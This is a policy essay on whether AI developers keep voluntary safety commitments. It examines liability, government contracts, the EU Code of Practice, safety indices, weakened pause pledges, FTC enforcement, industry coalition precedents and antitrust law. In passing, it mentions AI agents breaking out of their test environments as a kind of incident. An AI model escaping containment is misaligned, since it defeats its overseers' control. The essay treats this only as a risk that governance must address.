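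Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* recommends punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been far worse. A court would charge the developer more than the actual harm while the developer could still pay. This works only if such accidents happen before a catastrophe and courts can judge how close they came to one.

Limited assets are a smaller problem for the leading companies than they were. Trout calculated in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay $20 billion in damages, but doubted that start-ups such as Anthropic could. Anthropic's cash reserves have since grown far beyond that sum. Companies this rich would be unable to pay in full only if the harm reached hundreds of billions of dollars, which is also far more than insurers will cover.

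Lawmakers have done little to strengthen liability. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's SB 53 does not focus on liability for harm and caps penalties at $1 million. If complying costs $6 million a year, a single $1 million fine would not deter a company even if the state were certain to catch it. Liability also cannot pay for research that benefits every developer, as an advocate of stronger liability concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI.

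### Governments as buyers

A government can write safety commitments into its contracts without passing a law. The reward for companies can be large. A $200 million contract with a 10 percent profit margin earns a company $20 million in profit, enough to pay for more than three years of compliance in the earlier example. Taxpayers bear the cost if fewer companies bid or if bidders charge more.

The US government already attaches conditions to the models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and to write these requirements into contracts. A vendor that broke them could lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system. Contracts could require an independent safety audit in the same way. But whoever controls purchasing chooses the conditions, so a developer that adopts a commitment to please one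 administration may have to defend it to the next. The Defense Department used its buying power to punish Anthropic for keeping a safety limit.

The other danger is that buyers reward paperwork rather than actual safety. From the end of 2017, the Defense Department required contractors that handled sensitive information to follow a cybersecurity standard, but it largely let them vouch for their own compliance. In 2019 its inspector general found that contractors were not consistently following the standard. The Department has since begun phasing in outside assessments, which cost more and burden small contractors most.

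Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly deceives the US government to get paid can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties, and an employee who exposes the fraud can receive a share. In 2025, Raytheon and two related companies agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle claims that Raytheon had not met cybersecurity requirements. The Act raises both the chance that someone reports a breach (*d*) and the amount the company stands to lose if they do (*P*). It doesn't apply to a promise made at a White House ceremony, because the government pays nothing in return.

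### What signatories of the EU Code gain

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on every company that sells a general-purpose AI model in the EU. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they meet those duties. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. Developers that follow it assess severe risks before release, bring in outside evaluators in most cases, and report serious incidents.

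Signing the Code is voluntary. If a company signs, the Commission focuses on whether it follows the Code instead of asking it to justify its own method of compliance. The Commission can also take the company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Companies that do not sign must prove compliance in another way and can expect more requests for information.

More than two dozen companies signed in the first weeks, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and demanded more than the Act. The leading Chinese developers did not sign at the start either. Meta gave up the easier route to compliance but still had to follow the Act, so it gained less from staying out than it would have from staying out of a purely voluntary programme.

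These benefits were worth little in the first year, because the Commission could not yet fine anyone and had promised to treat signatories that were still catching up as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion. Even a 1 percent chance of that fine has an expected cost of $15 million, more than twice the cost of compliance in the earlier example.

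Companies can be fined for breaching the Act whether or not they sign the Code, but signing gives them a cheaper and more predictable way to avoid a fine. If the Commission is too lenient with signatories, it will attract companies that want less scrutiny. If it offers them too little, more companies may refuse to sign, as Meta did. The public bears the risk if the Commission misjudges this, because officials will look less closely at how signatories comply.

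Some American states offer a stronger legal benefit. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity standard a defence against certain lawsuits after a data breach. A similar defence would be valuable to AI developers, but it would weaken the incentive to prevent harm that liability creates, and a company could keep the protection after the standard it followed had fallen behind the technology. Amodei rejects such a defence in his proposal for a federal law.

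### Certificates with more than one level

A single certificate does not distinguish a company that barely passes from one that does much more. *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (Brookings, 2024) proposes a minimum standard that everyone must meet, with market rewards for companies that exceed it. The idea comes from a cybersecurity proposal in which government and industry would create incentives for higher levels of practice. The paper also proposes continuing oversight with penalties, because a voluntary code has no enforcement and is only as strong as its weakest member.

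Adding higher levels to a programme would ease the choice between making it so strict that few companies join and so lenient that buyers learn little from it. Singapore has labelled smart home devices this way since 2020. Its cybersecurity label has four levels. The higher ones involve independent testing, and home routers must meet at least the lowest. Manufacturers pay for the tests and hope to recover the cost from buyers.

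For frontier AI, the difficulty is finding buyers who will pay for protection against catastrophes. If the top certification level earns developers nothing, either none will seek it or the certifier will make it easier to reach. Governments could supply that demand, for instance by requiring the top level for work with classified information. Courts could support the lowest level. Brookings notes that doctors risk liability if they fall short of their profession's standards, and AI developers could face the same risk if they fall short of a recognised minimum.

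On the day of the Accord, Republican senator Thom Tillis suggested some form of certification, possibly similar to international quality-management standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Certification under those standards depends mainly on whether a company has sound procedures and follows them. A developer with a dangerous model could meet that requirement, so useful certification would also need to include tests of the model itself.

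### How credible was the threat of a law?

The threat of a harsher law encourages companies to join only if joining makes the law less likely. The threat works best when lawmakers can pass the law but would choose not to if the companies behaved well.

On 29 September 2026, the day of the Accord, Democratic senator Mark Warner tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

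Republican senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill by objecting to Warner's request for unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The outcome is therefore little evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill. Cruz thought it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted federal standards to address the growing variety of state laws. He said he was still working with senators from both parties on a bill about catastrophic risk, but Everett and Gold (2026) reported that same day, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that bipartisan talks had stalled.

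The opposition did not simply follow party lines. Two weeks earlier, Republican Rand Paul had blocked a bill by fellow Republican John Kennedy that would have required developers to install a "kill switch", according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul feared that such a broad rule would cover search engines and medical software.

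The Accord may have made a law slightly less likely in the short run. House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the companies' principles outside the White House without committing to legislation. But he had already said on 13 September that Congress should not rush, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), so he would probably have resisted a bill anyway. On this evidence, the companies faced little immediate risk of legislation in September, and signing gave them little protection.

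The November elections changed this. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Even with every Democrat's support, a safety bill would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

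AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported in December that Democrats also had not agreed on the core of a bill or on whether it should override state laws. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits, was nevertheless more hopeful than a year earlier. A modest law on audits or incident reports therefore looked possible in the next Congress, while a strict one would probably need Trump's consent or a serious accident that changed Republican minds.

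The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was severe enough to worry developers because it would let the government license independent assessors and, in an "imminent catastrophic risk", suspend a company's AI development. As introduced in July, it also offered companies something they wanted by stopping states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November one of its two lead sponsors, Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline under which stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The change removed much of the companies' commercial reason to support the bill.

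State laws were the more immediate pressure. California's SB 53 had been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also had a frontier safety law, and Connecticut's governor had signed a broad AI law despite an industry request to veto it. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a Republican legislator in Utah planned to bring back a bill on safety protocols and incident reports. Democrats had just taken full control of six more state governments.

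These laws seem to have influenced what companies ask for. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported in June that OpenAI wanted Congress to build on state measures, including the Illinois law, which Anthropic also supported. Earlier Republican efforts had instead sought to override state laws. But a company that expects more state laws has more reason to lobby over their content than to join a coalition, because no coalition can promise that 50 legislatures won't pass them.

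### Rewards for joining and penalties for cheating

| | Reward for joining | Penalty for breaking the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Lower premiums, but small while cover is limited | Insurer refuses a claim or ends the cover |
| Liability | A better defence in court | Damages up to the company's assets, often years later |
| Government purchasing | Access to contracts | Lost contracts, and triple damages for fraud |
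| EU Code | Simpler compliance and more predictable enforcement | Loss of those benefits, and a fine if the company also breaks the Act |
| Tiered certification | Whatever buyers will pay for a higher level | Loss of the level |
| Threat of a law | A lower chance of the law, if legislators respond to good conduct | A higher chance of the law, which falls on every company |

The threat of a law is better at getting companies to join than at getting them to keep their commitments. A member that cheats saves the whole cost of compliance, but if Congress responds with a law, its honest competitors bear most of the consequences. Liability gives a company only a modest reason to join, but it is better at discouraging cheating because a broken promise can become evidence against that company alone.

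Purchasing rules do both, and a government could start with its next contract. But they influence only companies that want government contracts, and Anthropic kept growing after it lost the Defense Department's business. The EU can reach any developer that sells in Europe, whether or not it wants public contracts, because a statute backs the Code.

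## Do companies that join behave more safely?

A company may sign a safety commitment and carry on as before, or sign because it already does what the commitment asks. Its behaviour stays the same in both cases, but the second makes the programme look successful. To measure the effect of joining, researchers have to estimate what members would have done if they had stayed out. They have done this for chemical plants, which have reported their pollution for decades, but for AI developers they have mostly checked only what companies did after signing.

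### What the signatories of 2023 disclosed

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded all 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. It turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own publications showed it had done what the question asked, so leaks and news reports did not count. Two researchers independently graded every company, using evidence up to the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

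The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before evidence collection ended.

The companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92 percent, but those that make no audio or images passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84 percent. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of them earned nothing. Some of the 11 hardly develop models, and others may have good security but prefer not to describe it. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three available points, so companies can evidently disclose something about their security.

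The 16 companies seem to have kept their promises most reliably where they had a commercial reason to do so. All of them published what their models can do, which also advertises the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company kept its promise to help citizens understand the technology.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. But the two comparisons largely overlap, because six of the seven July signatories belong to the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored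 37 percent. These figures therefore cannot separate the effect of signing early from that of belonging to the Forum or of being a large developer that publishes a lot.

The researchers gave a company zero on a question when they found no published proof, so a zero doesn't show that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company could therefore score badly despite keeping its promises in private, or score well by publishing a policy it ignored.

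The study also has no comparison group, so even a perfect score would not show that a company acted because it had signed. To show that, a researcher would need to compare signatories with similar developers that did not sign, before and after July 2023. The obvious candidates, xAI and Mistral, both started in 2023, so they have no earlier record.

### How the companies looked in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers more than any single pledge. The Institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, so it is not a neutral judge. It asked seven experts to grade nine developers on 37 indicators, using public material and a survey of the companies. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach and the Accord. On the Institute's scale, a C is worth 2 points.

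| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 | Signed at Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | Yes |

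The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring companies in the index both signed the Seoul commitments, and Alibaba, which did not sign, scored higher than two companies that did. Every signatory had promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Z.ai, which signed under its former name, Zhipu, still had not published one in the summer of 2026. The Institute also recommended that Mistral publish a full framework. Both companies are more than a year late, and the commitments contain no penalty for missing the deadline.

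Four of the eight companies that appeared in the Future of Life Institute's previous index received a lower grade in the new one, and only Meta received a higher one. A lower grade does not prove that a company is doing less, because the reviewers may have become stricter or may expect more as models become more capable. No company received more than a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans to keep control of highly advanced AI.

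### Promises that companies changed

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic made an unusually firm promise to pause if a model became dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards and these were not ready. It dropped this promise in the third version of the policy, in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on publishing risk reports and a roadmap for safety work.

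Under the new condition, Anthropic no longer promises to pause in a close race. The promise would matter most there, because a developer with a large lead can pause more easily and is under less pressure to compromise on safety.

According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some cite their competitors' actions. OpenAI, for example, has said since April 2025 that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

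Such clauses are not simply excuses. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, one company prevents less harm by holding its own back. In the model by Han and colleagues, the most successful companies were also careful only with those that had promised the same. But the more rivals a company has, the more likely it is that one of them will trigger the clause. Suppose a developer has five rivals, each with a 20 percent chance in a given year of releasing a model that would do so. The chance that at least one does is

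1 − 0.8⁵ = 67 percent

The developer also decides for itself whether the condition has been met. Once it relaxes its safeguards, its next model may trigger a similar clause in another developer's policy.

Companies sometimes hold back without a pledge. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI cited their recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of their safety standards. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had given up its formal duty to pause, so weakening the pledge did not mean that it would never slow down. But without a firm rule, outsiders can't say when Anthropic ought to pause next, or accuse it of breaking its word if it doesn't.

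### How much of the Accord is new?

The White House Accord probably has little additionality for the leading developers, meaning that it adds little to what they would have done anyway. Business Standard notes that AI developers already ran their own evaluations, attacked their own models to find weaknesses and published safety assessments. OpenAI also had an internal Safety Advisory Group and, since 2024, a board safety committee. About two weeks before the ceremony, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit embedded evaluators, which is more than the Accord's external audit requires. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU Code, which already calls for outside evaluators in most cases.

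The Accord could change more at companies with weaker safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. If xAI creates both and brings in an auditor because Musk signed, the Accord will have made a substantial difference at one company. Meta, which refused the EU Code, and Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, may also have safety practices to add. But companies like these lose nothing under the Accord if they do too little.

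The Accord requires each company to "empower" the internal team that checks its controls, but the signatories did not define the word. A strict reading might require even OpenAI and Google to change, because a team that executives can overrule has little power. The Institute's reviewers want OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, and they could not tell who at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment without executives' agreement.

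The Accord's wording is another difficulty. A former official who negotiated security agreements for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews it in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories write that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and the official would strike both words from a contract because nobody can prove such a statement false. This is a little harsh, since the Accord also says that the companies "are committed to doing this", in a passage quoted by The Western Journal. That sounds much more like a promise, and a company that breaks a public promise can get into legal trouble.

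### When a broken promise counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, including deceptive claims that a company made voluntarily. Under a test the agency set out in 1983, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove intent to deceive.

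The agency has long used this power against companies that break their own privacy policies. Most cases end in a settlement and an order that typically lasts 20 years. The company must stop making the false claim, and often has to set up a compliance programme and submit to outside assessments. It usually pays no fine for a first offence, but breaking the order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. Facebook settled a privacy case in 2011, then paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had broken the resulting order.

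Another remedy, making a company delete its models, could worry an AI developer more. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had kept pictures it promised to delete. Everalbum had to delete the pictures and the facial-recognition models it had trained with its users' data. The FTC might struggle to justify the same penalty for a developer that skipped a promised safety test, because that developer would not have obtained its training data by deception.

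Safety pledges are harder for the FTC to enforce than privacy policies. A subscriber who chose an assistant because it would not keep private conversations has plainly relied on that promise. Few subscribers choose an assistant because of its biological-weapons tests, so a company could argue that its promise to run them was not material. The FTC would have a stronger case if a business had bought AI agents after reading that they stay within their instructions.

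A company can also avoid a charge of deception by openly changing its policy before it changes its conduct, as Anthropic did in February. The law therefore discourages companies from secretly breaking their promises more than from openly dropping them. It may also encourage vague pledges, since violations of those are hard to prove.

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026, the day after the Accord, that it is investigating the industry. Two weeks later it sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). It asked for records of security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials. The agency could use these to compare what the companies told customers with what they did, though it has not said that this is the basis of its investigation.

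On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic published its prospectus the same day and warned in it that the probe could bring significant costs and changes to its models' design. By early November the FTC had announced no legal action and no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

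Companies may learn more from the investigation about their standing with the administration than about the penalty for breaking promises. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the task force President Trump set up in October. Anthropic told investors that it expected disproportionate scrutiny from the government, and Curi thinks the demand for testimony appears to confirm this. But people at other AI companies received similar demands, so the evidence that the agency is singling out Anthropic is weak so far.

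States can bring their own cases. On 14 October, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of ChatGPT. Many of these laws allow fines for a first offence. These laws also make it harder for a federal administration to protect a company it likes.

### Cleaner chemical plants, or just cleaner reputations?

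In December 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies feared new laws and a loss of public trust. In 1988 their trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, with codes of practice on matters such as pollution, accident prevention and emergency planning. Members had to take part, but they assessed their own progress, and the association had no real penalties for those that fell behind.

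Since 1987 US law has required manufacturing plants to report their toxic emissions, so researchers could compare members with outsiders using data that the programme did not control. The comparison has to be about change over time:

effect of joining = change among members − change among similar outsiders

Suppose members cut their emissions by 20 percent, from 100 to 80, while outsiders cut theirs by 30 percent, from 60 to 42. Members can truthfully advertise their improvement, but it doesn't show that the programme worked, because outsiders improved more without joining.

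*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tracked about 3,600 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with the emissions expected from a plant of that size and type. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join the industry's self-regulation program. After joining, they improved more slowly than companies that stayed out, although they presumably had more easy improvements left to make.

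Companies may have joined because they expected pollution problems, in which case it would be unfair to blame the programme for those problems. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) applied instrumental variables to data on about 3,300 plants from 1988 to 2001. This technique tries to isolate the part of a company's decision to join that was unrelated to its own pollution. The paper estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset more than three years of the average decline.

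The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. Both estimates depend on the same kind of statistical correction, so the exact numbers should be treated with caution. But the difference makes economic sense, because an explosion can kill a company's own workers, stop its production and damage the whole industry's reputation, while routine pollution mostly harms people nearby. Members may have used the programme to reduce accidents, which they already had reason to prevent, and used its good name as cover for their pollution.

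If that is right, an AI coalition is more likely to stop agents from breaking out of their test environments than to stop strangers from misusing a model, because a breakout embarrasses the developer.

### Do outside audits help?

The chemical association later required members to have outsiders certify their management systems by the mid-2000s. The studies above end before then, so they show how the programme performed when companies assessed themselves. ISO 14001, an environmental standard published in 1996, used outside auditors from the start. A certified company must set environmental goals, assign responsibility for them and correct its failures, but the standard sets no limit on how much a plant may pollute.

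Potoski and Prakash studied ISO 14001 at more than 3,000 American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. After accounting for how likely each facility was to seek certification, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) found that certified facilities spent less time in violation of air-pollution law than they would have otherwise. A companion paper, *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), found that certified facilities also reduced their toxic emissions more.

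They say ISO 14001 has "weak swords" because it requires audits but does not make companies publish the results, and has few penalties beyond losing the certificate. Their evidence suggests that even this is better than self-assessment. But the certified plants were under other pressures too. They all had a regulator with legal powers, and from 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to get certified, so for some companies a large contract depended on certification. Both pressures are weaker for an AI developer that signed the Accord.

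Who hires the auditor also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly selected about half of 473 plants for a different system, in which the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had some of their measurements checked. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than those under the usual system to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants responded by polluting less. Under the Accord, each developer will choose its own auditor, and probably pay it too.

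### Why nuclear operators policed each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within the year, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees titled his history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because another serious accident at any plant could have ended the whole industry.

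INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. Some of its members are engineers and managers from other companies, who know what a well-run plant looks like and where people hide problems. The team watches staff at work and reads their paperwork, and INPO then gives the plant a confidential grade from 1 to 5. At an annual meeting, the chief executives see how each other's plants have done, so those with poor grades have to face the people whose businesses they are endangering.

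The operators' mutual insurer also requires them to belong to INPO, and bad INPO grades can raise their premiums. Under federal law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country has to help pay the rest.

Rees thinks that INPO could not have succeeded without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. His best example is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised its managers privately for years without effect. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that its senior managers were to blame, and they soon left.

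American reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns at the end of the 1980s than at the start. Nobody can say how much of this decline was due to INPO, because every operator had joined and the government tightened its own rules during the same years. Both INPO and the Commission also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. Still, INPO's members had much more to lose by cheating than the chemical companies did.

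### The climate alliances that fell apart

A coalition can also fail because outsiders attack it. In 2020 and 2021, asset managers, banks and insurers formed alliances whose members promised to cut the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050. US Republican politicians accused them of conspiring against oil and coal companies, and some threatened antitrust action.

The prospect of a lawsuit, and of losing business from Republican states, was enough to make insurers and banks abandon their net-zero alliances before any court ruled on whether the alliances broke the law. Munich Re left the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in March 2023, citing antitrust risk. That May, 23 state attorneys general wrote to the members questioning whether the alliance was legal, and many more left within weeks. It closed in 2024. The six largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance between December 2024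 and January 2025, around Trump's return to office. The remaining banks loosened the alliance's rules in April 2025 and shut it down in October. The asset managers' initiative suspended its work days after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left in January 2025.

The alliances may not have achieved much anyway. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) uses loan records from 19 European countries to compare banks with and without climate commitments. Banks that already lent heavily to polluting industries were more likely to make a commitment, and their sustainability ratings rose when they did. But their lending to these industries then changed no differently from that of other banks. Any reduction due to the commitments was at most 2.6 percent.

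Members improved their reputations as soon as they joined and gave up little until political attacks made membership a burden. They then had almost nothing to lose by leaving. Nuclear operators could not have left INPO so easily, because their insurer required membership and a regulator was watching. The President's support protects the AI Accord from this kind of attack for now, but companies that joined to please his administration may leave if the next one opposes the accord.

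### What AI developers could copy

An AI coalition has the advantage of being small. With six signatories, the chief executives can watch each other closely, and no company can go unnoticed as a chemical company could in a larger group. But if one company leaves, the coalition loses a large part of the industry.

INPO would be harder to copy than it looks, because AI developers compete for the same customers. In the 1980s most American electricity companies were regional monopolies, so a plant manager in Ohio lost no customers by describing a near miss to a colleague from Georgia. An AI developer's detailed account of how a model escaped from its test environment might reveal how the company trains its models, and no developer will want a rival's engineers spending two weeks in its offices. A coalition would do better with embedded evaluators, who could pass on warnings without revealing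 company secrets.

Such evaluators would also have to work much faster than INPO's inspectors. A nuclear reactor changes little in the two years between INPO's visits, whereas Anthropic released new versions of its leading models in both September and November 2026. An audit that took a year would describe models that customers had stopped using. The chemical industry took more than 15 years to move from self-assessment to outside certification, and at that pace AI developers would still be assessing themselves in 2040.

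Researchers could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because every plant had to file emissions reports, whether or not its owner was a member. AI has no comparable record yet. According to Curi, the Super Intelligence Force announced in October that all AI companies must report safety incidents immediately. If the government published these reports, researchers could begin to compare signatories with other developers.

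Comparing developers by the number of incidents they report could be misleading. Suppose a careful developer has 10 incidents in a year and notices nine of them, while a careless one has 30 and notices only six. The careless developer would report fewer incidents and look safer. Chemical plants can estimate most of their emissions from the materials they use, but an AI developer has to look for incidents, and it will look less hard if it expects to suffer for what it finds.

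## May competitors lawfully agree on safety?

AI developers are direct rivals, unlike the nuclear operators of the 1980s, and rivals who agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law even if they mean well. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, formerly xAI). They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development and so made subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

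The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and object only to the companies agreeing to slow down. American antitrust law makes the same distinction.

### How a court applies Section 1

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Anyone who sues under it must first prove an agreement, which can be informal but needs at least two parties. If OpenAI slows down because it sees Anthropic slowing down, neither has agreed to anything, even if each expected the other to react. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege facts that suggest an agreement, because similar behaviour alone is not enough.

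The subscribers rely heavily on public statements. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. The complaint also cites the July letter from developers' employees. But the evidence of an agreement looks weak, because praising an essay is not the same as promising to slow down by a certain amount, and the letter asked for government action.

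However, companies can agree without negotiating. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked them to restrict how other cinemas showed their films. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy because each distributor knew that the others had received the request and that the plan depended on all of them. If the AI companies had followed their endorsements with pauses of the same length, the subscribers would have a much better case. This may be one reason Amodei was careful to call Anthropic's November delay unilateral.

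The subscribers also have to show that they lost something. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which consumers claimed that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because the consumers had no evidence that they would otherwise have had better search engines. The AI subscribers would similarly need evidence that better models would have reached them sooner.

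Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, the court chooses between two tests. It condemns some kinds of agreement, mainly those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, without hearing any justification. Lawyers call these agreements per se illegal. The court judges most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also benefits competition, but they still lose if the plaintiff shows they could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

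A successful private plaintiff recovers three times the loss, and each member of a conspiracy is liable for the whole sum. If a six-month pause cost 30 million subscribers $2 of value a month, their loss would be $360 million, and any one of the companies might have to pay the full $1.08 billion. State attorneys general can also sue. For the clearest violations, the Justice Department can prosecute executives, who face up to ten years in prison.

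### Why danger is a poor defence

A court could easily classify a coordinated pause as a restriction of output, because competitors agree to stop developing or selling a product for a while. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a college sports association's limits on how many football games its members could show on television. The Court wrote that it would ordinarily condemn limits on output without further inquiry. It applied the rule of reason instead because colleges cannot hold a competition at all without agreeing on some rules, but it still ruled against the association.

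AI developers would struggle to use the same exception, since each can build and sell a model without its rivals' consent. They could try another argument Felstead mentions, that courts are sometimes reluctant to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with.

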